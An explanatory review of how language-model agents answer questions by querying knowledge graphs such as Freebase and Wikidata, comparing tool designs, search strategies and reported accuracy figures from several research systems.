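# How language-model agents navigate knowledge graphs, and how they fail

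## Knowledge graphs, tool calls and agents

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between entities such as people, places, films and companies. Search engines, online shops and banks keep such graphs for their own use, and volunteers maintain large public ones. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer questions from a knowledge graph if it has software tools for looking up facts. In the most flexible arrangement, the model decides what to look up first, reads the result, decides what to look up next, and continues until it has an answer. Researchers call a model that works this way an agent.

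In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) trace the phrase "knowledge graph" to at least 1972 and its modern use to 2012, when Google announced its own knowledge graph. They acknowledge that researchers still disagree about the definition, and they broadly define a knowledge graph as a graph of data about the real world, whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them.

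### A graph of six facts

A knowledge graph stores information as triples, each with a subject, a relation, and an object. Six triples are enough to make a graph you can search by hand.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Jaws | directed by | Steven Spielberg |
| Jaws | release year | 1975 |
| Lincoln | directed by | Steven Spielberg |
| Steven Spielberg | date of birth | 18 December 1946 |
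| Steven Spielberg | place of birth | Cincinnati |
| Cincinnati | located in | Ohio |

To answer the question "What is the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*?", a searcher has to start from the topic entity, the entity named in the question, which here is *Jaws*. No triple links *Jaws* directly to a birthplace, but two relations lead away from it. "Release year" leads to 1975, a value with no further links. "Directed by" leads to Steven Spielberg, which is one hop. Spielberg has four links, which are his date of birth, his place of birth, and the two "directed by" links from the films, which a searcher can also follow backwards. "Place of birth" leads to Cincinnati, the answer, on the second hop. The two triples used form the answer path. A third hop would reach Ohio, which doesn't answer this question, so the searcher also has to know when to stop.

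A person does all this at a glance because they can see the whole table. In a graph with billions of triples, a famous director may have hundreds of links, and the searcher sees only the ones it retrieves.

To explain why someone might choose a graph over the older, more familiar table, Hogan and colleagues imagine a Chilean tourism board that wants to record events. The board starts with a table that has columns for name, venue, type, start and end. It then finds events that have names in several languages, more than one venue, or dates that haven't been set, and each time it has to redesign the table and reload the data. After enough redesigns, it has a set of relations that each join two things, which is effectively a graph. If the board had started with a graph, it could have added new kinds of links as needed and left out links for facts it didn't have. Graph query languages can also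 follow chains of links of any length.

This tolerance for gaps makes empty results hard to interpret. If the table above had no birthplace for Spielberg, a lookup would return nothing, and the searcher couldn't tell whether the fact was missing or they had asked for the wrong relation.

### Freebase and Wikidata

Two public graphs recur throughout the research. The company Metaweb launched Freebase in 2007 as a site that anyone could edit, like Wikipedia, but contributors entered links between entities instead of prose. Google bought Metaweb in 2010, announced in December 2014 that it would close Freebase, and shut it down on 2 May 2016, according to *freebase-triples* (Chah, 2017). A download of the data is still available, though Google's *Data Dumps* page describes it as outdated and unsupported. Google put its size at 1.9 billion triples, but Chah counted 3.13 billion and judged nearly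 60 per cent of them redundant, partly because Freebase stores some facts twice, once in each direction.

Freebase is awkward to read because it identifies every entity by a machine code, such as /m/02mjmr for Barack Obama, although its relations have legible names such as /people/person/place_of_birth. A model that reads the raw data can therefore tell what kind of link it is looking at, but not which entity the link leads to until a tool fetches the name. Freebase also routes some facts through an intermediate node that corresponds to nothing in the world. In Chah's example, the statement that Obama is notable as US President uses one triple to link Obama to an anonymous "mediator" node and further triples to link the mediator to the office. Anything that follows the links therefore needs two hops for what most readers would call one fact.

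Wikidata is still active. The Wikimedia Foundation, which also hosts Wikipedia, launched it in October 2012, and by October 2026 it held more than 123 million entries. Automated programs had copied many of these in bulk from other databases. Its identifiers are opaque too, which helps distinguish things that share a name. Elvis Presley the singer is Q303, and the album *Elvis Presley* is Q610926.

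Experiments on a live graph are hard to repeat because the same query may return a different answer next month. A frozen graph avoids this problem but becomes steadily more out of date. Repeatability is presumably part of why researchers still favour Freebase, which closed a decade ago. In *GraphWalker*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran their agent against the whole of Freebase.

### Tool calls and the agent loop

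A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a database itself. But a developer can describe a few functions in the model's instructions and specify a format for requesting them. When the model writes a request in that format, known as a tool call, an ordinary program runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

Xu and colleagues gave their agent two tools for the graph. The first, get_relations, takes an entity and returns the names of all its relations. The second, get_triples, takes an entity and a choice of those relations and returns the matching triples. On the graph of six facts, the model would call get_relations on *Jaws* and receive "directed by" and "release year", then call get_triples with "directed by" and receive Spielberg. It would repeat both calls from Spielberg to reach Cincinnati, making four calls for two hops. The agent's trace is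 the record of the calls, their results and whatever the model wrote in between.

The pattern of alternating between thought, action and observation goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In its notation, the agent at step *t* has a context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has observed and done so far, and a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible next action. ReAct enlarges the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible pieces of text. An action from L is a thought, for example "I have the director, now I need his place of birth". A thought changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it is added to the context, where the model can read it at the next step.

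ReAct's question-answering experiments used Wikipedia text rather than a knowledge graph. The model, Google's PaLM-540B, could search for a page and read its first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given string, or finish with an answer. These tools were deliberately weaker than the best search software of the day, so that the model would have to reason its way to the right page. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, alternating between thoughts and actions matched the reference answer exactly 27.4 per cent of the time, against 25.7 per cent for actions without thoughts. The same model scored 29.4 per cent when it reasoned step by step from memory, without tools. On FEVER, which asks whether a claim is true, the agent scored 60.9 per cent, against 56.3 per cent for reasoning from memory. The best HotpotQA score among these prompting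 methods, 35.1 per cent, came from a hybrid that ran the agent first and used the model's memory if the agent ran out of steps.

So the tools did not reliably improve accuracy, but they did change the kinds of mistakes the model made. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA attempts by each method. When the model answered from memory, 56 per cent of its failures involved hallucination (invented facts or reasoning), compared with none of the agent's. Of the agent's failures, 47 per cent were reasoning errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions, and in another 23 per cent the search had returned nothing useful. These are small samples from one model that is now four years old, but both kinds of failure have counterparts on graphs.

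### Three ways to use a graph

One can also get answers out of a knowledge graph without an agent. The older method is to translate the question into a complete query and run it once. SPARQL is the standard language for this, and the *Jaws* question looks roughly as follows, with the identifiers simplified:

```
SELECT ?city WHERE {
  Jaws     directed_by      ?person .
  ?person  place_of_birth   ?city .
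}
```

The database finds every person and city that satisfy both lines. This is fast and exact, and no agent has to explore the graph. But whoever writes the query must know beforehand what the relations are called and that the path exists. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about Australia's majority party. A model sensibly translates it into a query with the relation "majority party", but the graph has no such relation, so the query fails. *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026; unrelated to GraphWalker) adds that a model trying to repair a faulty query often ends up in an endless cycle of corrections.

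Another method is to retrieve part of the graph around the topic entity and put its triples in the prompt for the model to answer from. The model gets many triples at once but cannot retrieve more, so it cannot use any that the retriever left out. Graph size is also a problem. Ghandi and colleagues point to corporate supply-chain graphs, which often start at hundreds of thousands of nodes and would not fit in any prompt.

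The model can also explore the graph step by step, using the result of each lookup to choose the next. Only this approach makes it an agent. On the Australian question, Sun and colleagues show the agent finding a triple that names Anthony Albanese as prime minister and answering with his party. The example illustrates recovery from a gap in the graph well, but it is an odd one to promote the method with, because the model supplied the party from its own memory. They count this as a strength, since the model and the graph each fill in what the other lacks. They may be right, but nobody can trace the last step of the answer to a stored fact.

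Ghandi and colleagues tested whether exploring a graph step by step helps in itself, using ten random 10-by-10 mazes stored as graphs. With the whole maze in its prompt, GPT-4.1 found a valid route through only one. With a tool that listed the open cells next to a given cell, it solved all ten. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in the same family, solved none either way, while o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, solved all ten without tools. Each cell also carried its straight-line distance to the goal, which helped the models using the tool but is not available in ordinary knowledge graphs. GPT-4.1 was much slower with the tool, averaging about 21 calls and 127 seconds per maze, compared with 13 seconds without it. These results suggest that the better argument for step-by-step exploration is that large graphs do not fit in a prompt, since whether it improves reasoning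 seems to depend a lot on the model.

### From path-walkers to trained agents

Other systems navigated knowledge graphs step by step before language models did. *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (2017) introduced MINERVA, which started at one entity and followed one labelled relation at each step until it reached an answer. Its main input was a structured query made up of an entity and a relation, such as Spielberg and "place of birth", with a blank for the answer. MINERVA learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. DeepPath, a forerunner from the same year, used the same kind of training to find paths between pairs of entities.

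In those years, much of the research on plain-English questions instead translated them into formal queries. Xu and colleagues give early examples from 2013 and 2015. Large language models began navigating knowledge graphs in 2023. StructGPT gave a language model ready-made functions for reading structured data, and Think-on-Graph prompted a model to choose which links to follow, without further training. Training returned soon afterwards. KG-Agent (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, to use 13 specialised tools. KG-R1 (2025) returned to reinforcement learning, though on portions of the graph extracted beforehand. GraphWalker (2026) trains its model first to imitate example walks and then by reinforcement learning on the full graph. In a sense, the field has returned to the method of 2017, now with a language model choosing the path.

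### The two hopes

People who build these agents expect them to invent fewer facts, since they can look facts up in a store instead of recalling them. They also expect the agents' steps to be checkable. Sun and colleagues claim that explicit paths let people trace an error to its origin and correct it, and Ghandi and colleagues describe each tool call as a verifiable reasoning step. Both expectations are reasonable, but giving a model tools does not guarantee either.

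An agent can walk the graph and still answer from memory, and a correct answer does not show which source it used. Sun and colleagues report that ChatGPT without a graph answered 63.3 per cent of the questions in WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), a widely used question set built on Freebase. With Think-on-Graph the figure rose to 76.2 per cent. The graph improved accuracy, but the model may have known many of the other answers before it looked anything up. For this reason, Ghandi and colleagues distrust Freebase and Wikidata questions and ran their main tests on artificial graphs with meaningless labels.

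An agent's trace contains tool results and the model's thoughts. The tool results come from ordinary software, so a reader who doubts one can run the same lookup again. The model writes the thoughts itself, and nothing in the loop forces the final answer to follow from them or from the tool results. Even among the correct ReAct answers that Yao and colleagues inspected, 6 per cent came with invented facts or reasoning. A trace shows what the agent looked up, but a reader needs an experiment to find out whether the answer depended on it, such as changing what the tool returns and seeing whether the answer changes.

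## The tools an agent is given and what it can see

GraphWalker's pair of lookup tools is one way to divide the work between model and software. At one extreme, the software performs only single lookups, and the model has to count, sort or compare the results by reading them. At the other, the model writes a complete query, and the database does the lookups and any counting, sorting or comparing.

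### Five tool sets

In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) deliberately limited the agent to four operations. Two list the relations leading out of or into an entity, and the other two list the entities that a chosen relation connects it to, in either direction. On the graph of six facts, asking for the relations that lead into Steven Spielberg would return "directed by", and following that relation backwards would return *Jaws* and *Lincoln*. The model could make calls for up to five turns per question. The questions came from ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), a standard set of multi-hop questions over Freebase, and the agent had access to a portion of Freebase with 2.59 million entities and 7,058 relations.

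*Search-on-Graph* (Sun, Mo and colleagues, 2026) puts all of this into a single call. (This is not the team behind Think-on-Graph, despite the shared surname.) The model supplies an entity, a direction and, optionally, specific relations. The call returns a table with one row per neighbour, showing the identifier and readable name of both the relation and the neighbour.

For GraphWalk's artificial graphs, Ghandi and colleagues gave the model three tools for exploring the graph: one finds nodes by the value of a property, one lists a node's direct neighbours and one lists the distinct values of a property. Another tool, "think", returns whatever text the model gives it, which leaves a note in the trace. Every other tool runs a ready-made query in Cypher, a query language for graph databases similar in purpose to SPARQL, and the model only fills in the blanks.

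*Graph Explorer* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives its agent tools to hop forwards and backwards along relations and to operate on whole sets of entities. Each hop produces a set with a short label, or handle, such as S1. Other tools use these handles to filter a set, sort it, keep its top few members, or find the union, intersection or difference of two sets.

Finally, a model can write the entire query. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), the model receives a description of the graph's types and properties, writes a Cypher query, and puts the result into words. If the query fails to run, the model sees the error message and gets one more try.

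| Tool set | Input | Output | What one call cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four verbs, Sun and Kazakov | An entity, or an entity and a relation | A list of relations or entities | Finding an entity by name, filtering, sorting, counting, combining lists |
| Search-on-Graph, Sun and colleagues | An entity, a direction and optional relations | A table of neighbours with a row count, or only relation names for a crowded node | Finding an entity by name, filtering by value, sorting, combining lists |
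| GraphWalk, Ghandi and colleagues | A property and value, a node, or a property alone | Matching nodes, all direct neighbours, or distinct values | Following only one chosen relation, counting, sorting, combining conditions |
| Graph Explorer, Chen and colleagues | Entity codes and a relation, or set handles | A new set with its handle, size and a preview | Repeating a hop an unspecified number of times |
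| Whole query, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru | A complete Cypher query | The query result or an error message | Work that is not a query over stored facts, such as forecasting |

An agent can work around many of these gaps by making more calls. If it has no tool for intersecting two lists, it can fetch both and look for names that appear in both, but this becomes error-prone when the lists are long. In the Search-on-Graph experiments, GPT-4o answered 75.1 per cent of CWQ questions correctly, but only 56.9 per cent of those asking for a superlative such as the largest or the earliest. Sun and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the need to retrieve and compare complete lists of candidates. Graph Explorer's agent could use its sorting tools for that comparison.

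GraphWalk's results on counting are more extreme. Ghandi and colleagues gave each of five models from 2024 and 2025 ten attempts at each of twelve question types. With tools, the models correctly answered 47 of 50 questions that asked for nodes with a given property, which can take just one tool call. They correctly answered none of the 100 questions that asked for a count of nodes or links. The lack of a counting tool probably isn't the only reason, because models given the whole graph in their prompt, including two additional reasoning models, counted correctly in only three of 140 attempts. These results are a good reason to have software do the counting.

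With set operations, an agent that queries one hop at a time can express most of what a whole query can, at least for the questions in CWQ. Chen and colleagues wrote a program that converts each question's reference SPARQL query into a sequence of Graph Explorer calls, and it succeeded for 27,679 of 27,734 questions. The program rejects patterns such as "follow this relation any number of times", which SPARQL can express in one line. An agent could still follow such a chain hop by hop, but it would have to detect the end of the chain itself.

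### The Giza question, call by call

Chen and colleagues illustrate their tools with a CWQ question: "Where are the Giza Pyramids located that appointed Hosni Mubarak to a governmental position?" The English is garbled, but the solution steps show that the answer must be a place that contains the pyramids and is the jurisdiction of a government post linked to Mubarak.

| Call | What the agent requests | Resulting set | Size |
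|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the entity "Nekropole von Gizeh" | S0, the pyramids | not given |
| 2 | Hop from the pyramids along "contained by" | S1, places that contain them | 2 |
| 3 | Find the entity "Hosni Mubarak" | S2, Mubarak | not given |
| 4 | Hop from Mubarak along "appointees" | S3, government posts | 2 |
| 5 | Hop from one of those posts along "jurisdiction of office" | S4, Egypt | 1 |
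| 6 | Intersect S1 and S4 | S5, Egypt | 1 |
| 7 | Read the name of the entity in S5 | none: the result is the text "Egitto" | – |

The agent then submits its answer with a separate call named Finish. "Egitto" is Italian for Egypt, and the name in the first call is German. Freebase stores names in many languages, and the software doesn't always show the English one. The intersection still works because the software compares machine IDs, and Egypt has the same ID in both sets.

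Mubarak and Egypt are two hops apart because the posts in S3 appear to be mediator nodes, like the one between Obama and the presidency in Chah's example. The agent finds two posts and follows only one, although the hop tool accepts a list of entities and could have followed both in the same call. Following one post happens to work here. If that post had belonged to another jurisdiction, S5 would have been empty, and the agent would have had no direct indication that the mistake was in call 5.

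By the time the agent asks for the intersection, it can no longer see what is in S1. Its prompt keeps only the two most recent results in full, and a short placeholder has replaced the list from call 2. A line in the prompt still records that S1 exists and has two members. The agent only has to write the handle, because the software has kept the full set. An agent with the four verbs would have to compare the two lists itself, so it would need to see both.

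### Acting on part of the graph

In Freebase, a single entity can have too many links to show in a prompt. An agent's designer therefore has to decide how much of each result to show and how long to keep it in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues describe the agent's position formally. At step *t* the environment has a hidden state *s*ₜ, which includes everything the tools have retrieved so far. The agent takes an action *u*ₜ, and the environment moves to a new state and returns an observation:

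(*s*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ) = *T*(*s*ₜ, *u*ₜ)

The history consists of the question *q* and every action and observation since: *h*ₜ = (*q*, *u*₁, *o*₁, …, *u*ₜ, *o*ₜ). In ReAct's notation, the policy chose each action on the basis of everything the agent had seen and done. Here a function φ shortens the history first, and the policy acts only on the result, the visible context *x*:

*x*ₜ₋₁ = φ(*h*ₜ₋₁),  *u*ₜ ~ π(*u*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁)

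The next action therefore depends only on the visible context. If φ removed a fact ten steps ago, that fact can't influence the agent's choice, even though the software still stores it.

In Graph Explorer, φ is a fixed set of rules. It always keeps the instructions, the question, the agent's past calls and one line for each set, giving its handle and size. It keeps the last two observations and replaces older ones with placeholders. It also limits each result to a preview and cuts off the text if the prompt is still too long. Separately, the software by default fetches at most 500 results per hop, 500 triples per entity and 2,000 relation names from Freebase.

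To measure how much these limits hide, Chen and colleagues ran the converted reference solutions and checked whether every code, relation name and handle was visible when a call needed it. Everything needed was visible for 74.4 per cent of CWQ questions and 84.6 per cent of WebQSP questions. For about a quarter of CWQ questions, then, the agent could not have followed the reference route from its prompt alone, though another route may have existed. When the team raised the limits to 20,000 for a random sample of 1,000 questions, the share that passed rose to 99 per cent. But the prompts became too long for efficient training, so the team kept the lower limits and trained only on routes that passed the check.

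The trained agent, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, used names it could not see in 99 of 1,000 attempts at CWQ questions. It answered nine of those 99 correctly, compared with 728 of the other 901. When one of these attempts failed, the first unseen name was most often that of a relation. The software doesn't block calls that use unseen names, and a relation recalled or guessed from training can be valid. It's hard to say how much harm the guessing did, since an agent may start guessing only after it has already gone wrong.

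Search-on-Graph keeps the whole search history in the prompt, which keeps earlier steps available but gives the model much more text to read. With GPT-4o on CWQ, the model read an average of 54,589 tokens (words or parts of words) per question, compared with 11,204 for Think-on-Graph, even though Search-on-Graph made fewer than half as many calls to the model. The total is high partly because the model rereads the accumulated history at every step.

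For crowded nodes, Search-on-Graph shortens the result and not the history. If an entity has more than 50 neighbours and the model hasn't specified a relation, the tool returns only the names of the relations. A search from the Netherlands would list "capital", "official language" and so on, and the model would make a second call to retrieve the capital. The tool still cuts off any result after 1,000 triples. Sun and colleagues compared output formats with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 200 questions that each need a single hop:

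| Output format | Tokens per question | Turns per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, a standard data format | 12,047 | 3.06 | 76.5% |
| Plain table | 7,982 | 3.05 | 74.5% |
| Plain table, relation names first for crowded nodes | 5,623 | 3.93 | 78.0% |

The differences in accuracy are only a handful of questions and could easily be due to chance, but the reduction in tokens is substantial. Listing relations first adds nearly one turn but still gives the model less than half as much text as JSON does.

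Seeing only part of a graph at a time can also help an agent. With a 100-node artificial graph in its prompt, o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, answered 59 of Ghandi and colleagues' 120 questions correctly. With 500 nodes, it answered only five correctly, although the graph still fitted within the prompt limit. GPT-4.1, which explored the graphs with tools, fell only from 35 correct answers to 32. The larger graphs also had more types of node and more properties, so the number of nodes may not account for the whole decline.

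### Four difficulties with the interface

Small models learn to use Python and web search fairly easily, but similar training produced poor results with Sun and Kazakov's four verbs. They attribute this to four difficulties created by a bare graph interface.

Lookups can fail silently. When a lookup finds nothing, the tool returns an empty list, written [], whether the fact is missing, the relation is wrong or the entity is misspelled. By contrast, failed Python code produces an error message with a line number, and even a badly worded web search usually brings back pages with some usable text. In Sun and Kazakov's experiments, at least 99 per cent of erroneous calls returned an empty list.

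The symbols are also opaque. Besides Freebase's machine codes, the agent has to use dotted relation names that nobody would write in a question. Sun and Kazakov describe every entity in their interface as a machine code, but this is hard to reconcile with how they score answers. They count an answer as correct via a tool only if it contains the exact text of an entity the tool returned. Unless the reference answers are also codes, at least some results must contain readable names.

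The agent also has to copy these codes from one call to the next. A human reader will understand if a model refers to Steven Spielberg as "Spielberg" or "the director", but a lookup needs his exact code, and one wrong character breaks the chain of calls. Graph Explorer's handles make this easier for set operations, since S4 is simpler to copy than m.0g93h27, but its hops still require the original codes.

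Finally, Sun and Kazakov argue that language models have had little exposure to this kind of task in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. That text contains many Python programs and their error messages, but presumably far fewer examples of anyone stepping through Freebase. This is plausible, but they infer it from the models' performance and have not measured it directly. They acknowledge that versions of the tools with readable names or unfamiliar content would be a better test.

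To estimate how much each difficulty matters, they used fixed rules to sort 2,119 wrong answers from their best agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Silent failure accounted for 55.2 per cent, opaque symbols for 23.6 per cent, lack of exposure for 13.4 per cent and carrying codes for 7.8 per cent. These figures describe symptoms, so finding an empty list where an error occurred doesn't prove that a more informative reply would have prevented the error.

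One experiment suggests that better error messages alone often do little to help an agent. Instead of an empty list, the tool returned a message that distinguished an entity missing from the graph from a relation that the entity did not have. In two training runs with these messages, the best scores on 200 questions were 37.0 and 36.5 per cent, compared with 34.0 per cent without them, a gain of five or six questions. Under a different training reward, the agent's performance collapsed even with the messages.

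### GPT-4o with the four verbs

To test whether model size alone explained the poor results, Sun and Kazakov gave the same four verbs to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, now an old model, without training it on the task. It followed the format almost perfectly, but only 6.2 per cent of its 500 answers contained the right one. It averaged 1.46 calls per question, which is usually too few for a multi-hop search when finding a relation and following it are separate calls. For about 78 per cent of the questions in a subset of 200, it reported being unable to retrieve something.

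Sun and Kazakov take this as evidence that an unfamiliar schema is an obstacle even for a large commercial model, though they grant that the test doesn't separate unfamiliarity from weak reasoning. The 6.2 per cent figure seems to reflect the model's willingness to answer as well as its ability to navigate. In Sun and colleagues' Search-on-Graph experiments, GPT-4o answered 51.7 per cent of CWQ questions correctly without a graph. The samples and prompts differed, but Sun and Kazakov's scoring was if anything more lenient, since it accepted any response that contained the correct answer. So GPT-4o, given the four verbs, seems to have often given up on questions it could have answered from memory. That may well be the right behaviour for an agent that is supposed to rely on the graph.

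With the Search-on-Graph tool, GPT-4o reached 75.1 per cent on CWQ. We can't attribute the whole difference from 6.2 per cent to the readable names, because the prompts and test questions also changed. Search-on-Graph's prompt included five worked examples, and its designers found that even one helped a lot. Sun and Kazakov report using no examples in their GPT-4o test in one part of their paper and five in another, so it isn't clear whether the two tests differed in this respect. Still, given the Search-on-Graph result, it is hard to argue that GPT-4o was incapable of navigating Freebase.

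### Changing the data behind the tools

In all these comparisons, the agent has a graph to work with. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru ask how much an agent gains from having one. Their paper, presented at a workshop of the 2026 VLDB database conference, uses 139 questions about a data centre's cooling equipment from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions. The benchmark's own agents search documents and spreadsheets for the answers.

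Mandarapu and Kunkunuru converted the same data into a graph of 12,647 nodes. To find out how many events a particular chiller had in 2019, an agent working from the documents must find the relevant records, check the dates and count, whereas an agent working from the graph can write a one-line Cypher query that returns the count. GPT-4 had solved 91 of the 139 questions, or 65 per cent, using the documents. With Cypher and the graph, it solved 114, or 82 per cent, while GPT-4o solved 115 and GPT-4.1 solved 116.

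Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the data model is the main bottleneck, but their experiment changed more than the data. The agents with the graph also had a different query language, a description of the schema and new prompts. The researchers acknowledge that a fair test would need a comparison with an ordinary relational database, which they did not run. Another weakness is that their pass rate and the benchmark's published results come from different scoring methods. On the benchmark's own scale for task completion, GPT-4 scored 0.665 with the graph and the newer GPT-4.1 scored 0.708. The best published result with documents was 0.65, for GPT-4.1, but a different judge scored it. The researchers' email addresses contain the name of Samyama, the graph database they used, so they may have a commercial interest in the result.

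Their record of failed prompts is more convincing. The first version solved only 55 per cent of the questions, fewer than GPT-4 had solved with the documents. The automatic description of the schema had listed generic fields such as "properties" instead of the property names, so the model wrote queries for a field that didn't exist. Once the prompt contained the right names, the pass rate on questions about equipment failures rose from 30 to 93 per cent, with no change to the graph.

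This makes whole queries attractive for a small, well-described graph. The one in this study had nine types of node and five types of link, which fit easily in a prompt. Freebase has thousands of relations, so the prompt may not include the names a model needs, and looking them up one entity at a time makes more sense. A query also can't produce what the database doesn't store. GPT-4o passed only eight of 20 mixed questions, 12 of which required forecasting or similar analysis.

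Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also tried letting an agent write to the graph. For 88 questions about ten types of equipment that the graph did not cover, a language model added the missing failure modes and sensors, and the system then answered from the enlarged graph. A model acting as judge accepted 72 of the answers. The software tagged each added node as model-derived. Without that tag, a later agent could not tell whether a node came from a maintenance record or from what a language model recalled from training.

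## Who decides the next step

The same lookup tools can support very different searches. At every hop, either the model or the code around it has to decide which relations to follow, which resulting entities to keep, whether to backtrack, and whether to stop and answer. A developer can fix most of these decisions in advance with a program that calls the model only at set points, or leave them all to the model. Many methods fall in between.

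### A fixed search that consults the model

Think-on-Graph leaves the model little freedom. Sun and colleagues built it around beam search, an old technique that explores several paths at once and keeps only the best few after each step. The number of paths it keeps is the width, *N*, and the number of hops it may take is the depth limit, *D*. They set both to 3. The search runs as follows:

1. The model picks out the topic entities in the question.
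2. The software lists every relation leading into or out of the last entity on each path.
3. The model scores the relations that seem most useful, and the software keeps the best *N*.
4. The software looks up the entities at the other end of those relations.
5. The model scores these entities, and the software again keeps the best *N* paths.
6. The model reads the paths and says whether it can answer. If it can, it does. If not, the search returns to step 2, unless it has reached the depth limit.

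In the question about Australia's majority party, the only topic entity is Canberra, so the search has to find the country first. In the first round, the model chooses three of Canberra's relations: "capital of", "country" and "territory". The first two lead to Australia, while "territory" leads to the Australian Capital Territory. Each relation leads to a single entity, so there is nothing to prune in step 5. The search now has three paths but only two entities to continue from. The second round finds the prime minister, whose party the model then supplies from memory.

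A fixed search has a maximum cost that anyone can work out beforehand. Each round takes at most *N* calls to the model to score relations, *N* calls to score entities and one call to check whether the evidence is sufficient. After *D* rounds, one more call produces the answer. The maximum is therefore

2*ND* + *D* + 1 = (2 × 3 × 3) + 3 + 1 = 22 calls.

This leaves out the call in step 1. Most searches ended early, and the average was 14.3 calls per question on CWQ and 11.2 on WebQSP.

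Most of these calls are for scoring, so Sun and colleagues tried replacing the model's scoring with SentenceBERT, a small program that measures how similar two texts are. This cut the maximum number of calls to four. With ChatGPT as the model, accuracy fell from 76.2 to 66.3 per cent on 1,000 WebQSP questions and from 58.8 to 51.7 per cent on 1,000 CWQ questions. Keeping five paths instead of three raised WebQSP accuracy only to 68.5 per cent.

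Sun and colleagues also tried a variant called ToG-R, in which the model still chooses the relations but the software picks at random which entities to continue from. ToG-R needs at most 13 calls to the model, and it scored 75.1 per cent on WebQSP and 59.2 per cent on CWQ, about the same as the full method. Sun and colleagues suggest that entities reached by the same relation are usually of the same kind and have similar relations, so it matters little which one the search continues from. The model is also given all the candidates before the software discards any, so the random choice can't remove an answer that the model would have identified. ToG-R did worse on SimpleQuestions, a set of one-hop questions, scoring 45.4 per cent against 53.6 for the full method. On the two main question sets, WebQSP and CWQ, using the model to make choices seems to have helped mainly with relations.

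Keeping several paths mattered even more. When the model was given only the highest-scoring path at each check, accuracy fell to 46.1 per cent on WebQSP and 30.1 per cent on CWQ. The same model scored higher without any graph, at 62.0 and 37.6 per cent. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to scoring errors that build up from hop to hop.

Some of the extra paths are useless. One question asks who influenced Arthur Miller and was himself influenced by Lucian. The best path runs from Miller through Shakespeare to Lucian, but another of the three goes from Miller to an unnamed education record and back to Miller. The algorithm allows such loops, although its depth limit keeps them short.

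Think-on-Graph also lets the model answer from memory. The prompt in step 6 has the model judge whether the triples "and your knowledge" are sufficient, and the prompt for the final answer also allows it to use its own knowledge. If the search reaches the depth limit without finding enough, the software drops the paths and has the model answer from memory alone. Sun and colleagues estimate that roughly 20 per cent of the correct answers relied only on the model's own knowledge, and about 7 per cent combined it with the graph. Because the method allows answers from memory, they should not be counted as disobedience.

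### Plans that can change

Beam search can't recover a path that it has dropped. If the right relation comes fourth in the scoring and the width is 3, the search goes on without it. Plan-on-Graph, a method from 2024, gives the model a way back. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Exemplar-Guided Planning*, describe how it works because they built their own system on top of it. (They are not the GraphWalker team.)

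In Plan-on-Graph, the model first breaks the question into sub-objectives. It then explores relations and entities in rounds, much as in Think-on-Graph, but it can extend some paths and leave others alone. After each round, the system records the triples found so far, the paths that led to them and the status of each sub-objective. If the model judges that it still can't answer, it reviews this record and decides whether the search has gone wrong. It can then name entities from earlier rounds that it wants to revisit. If *E* is the set of entities due for exploration next and *E*_add is the set that the model wants to go back to, the next round starts from both:

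*E* ← *E* ∪ *E*_add

The model therefore controls the plan and the backtracking, but the code still makes it explore, record, judge and reflect in that order.

A model can make a plan and stop before finishing it. In an example from Xu and colleagues, Plan-on-Graph was asked "What award winning movie was directed by angelina jolie?" It split the question into two sensible sub-objectives, identifying the films she directed and finding out which had won awards. It found *Unbroken*, recorded the awards as "Unknown", and answered *Unbroken* anyway. The reference answer was *In the Land of Blood and Honey*. The status record showed that the second sub-objective was unfinished, but the model decided when to stop, and no rule required it to complete every sub-objective first.

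For each new question, Exemplar-Guided Planning finds the most similar training questions and adds them to the prompt, together with the paths that solved them. The model gets these examples when it writes its sub-objectives and again when it chooses relations. Before comparing questions, the software replaces the names in the training questions with categories, so that a question about the director of *Jaws* looks like one about the director of any other film.

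The examples also limit the model's control. If a relation appears in one of the example paths and is available at the current entity, the software follows it whether or not the model chose it. In the notation of the paper, the relations followed in each round are

*R* = *R*_sel ∪ (*R*_cand ∩ *R*_guide),

where *R*_sel contains the model's choices, *R*_cand contains all the available relations and *R*_guide contains the relations from the examples. The model can add to the list suggested by past solutions but can't remove anything from it.

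With GPT-3.5, the examples raised accuracy from 79.7 to 83.6 per cent on WebQSP and from 60.2 to 63.8 per cent on CWQ. Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones helped:

| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.6% | 63.8% |
| No examples when writing the plan | 83.1% | 62.4% |
| No examples when choosing relations | 81.7% | 61.5% |
| Random examples instead of similar ones | 80.4% | 61.0% |
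| Plan-on-Graph without the additions | 79.7% | 60.2% |

The examples helped more with choosing relations than with planning. On the Jolie question, for instance, the improved system wrote almost the same two sub-objectives as before, but this time it explored both films and found an award for one of them.

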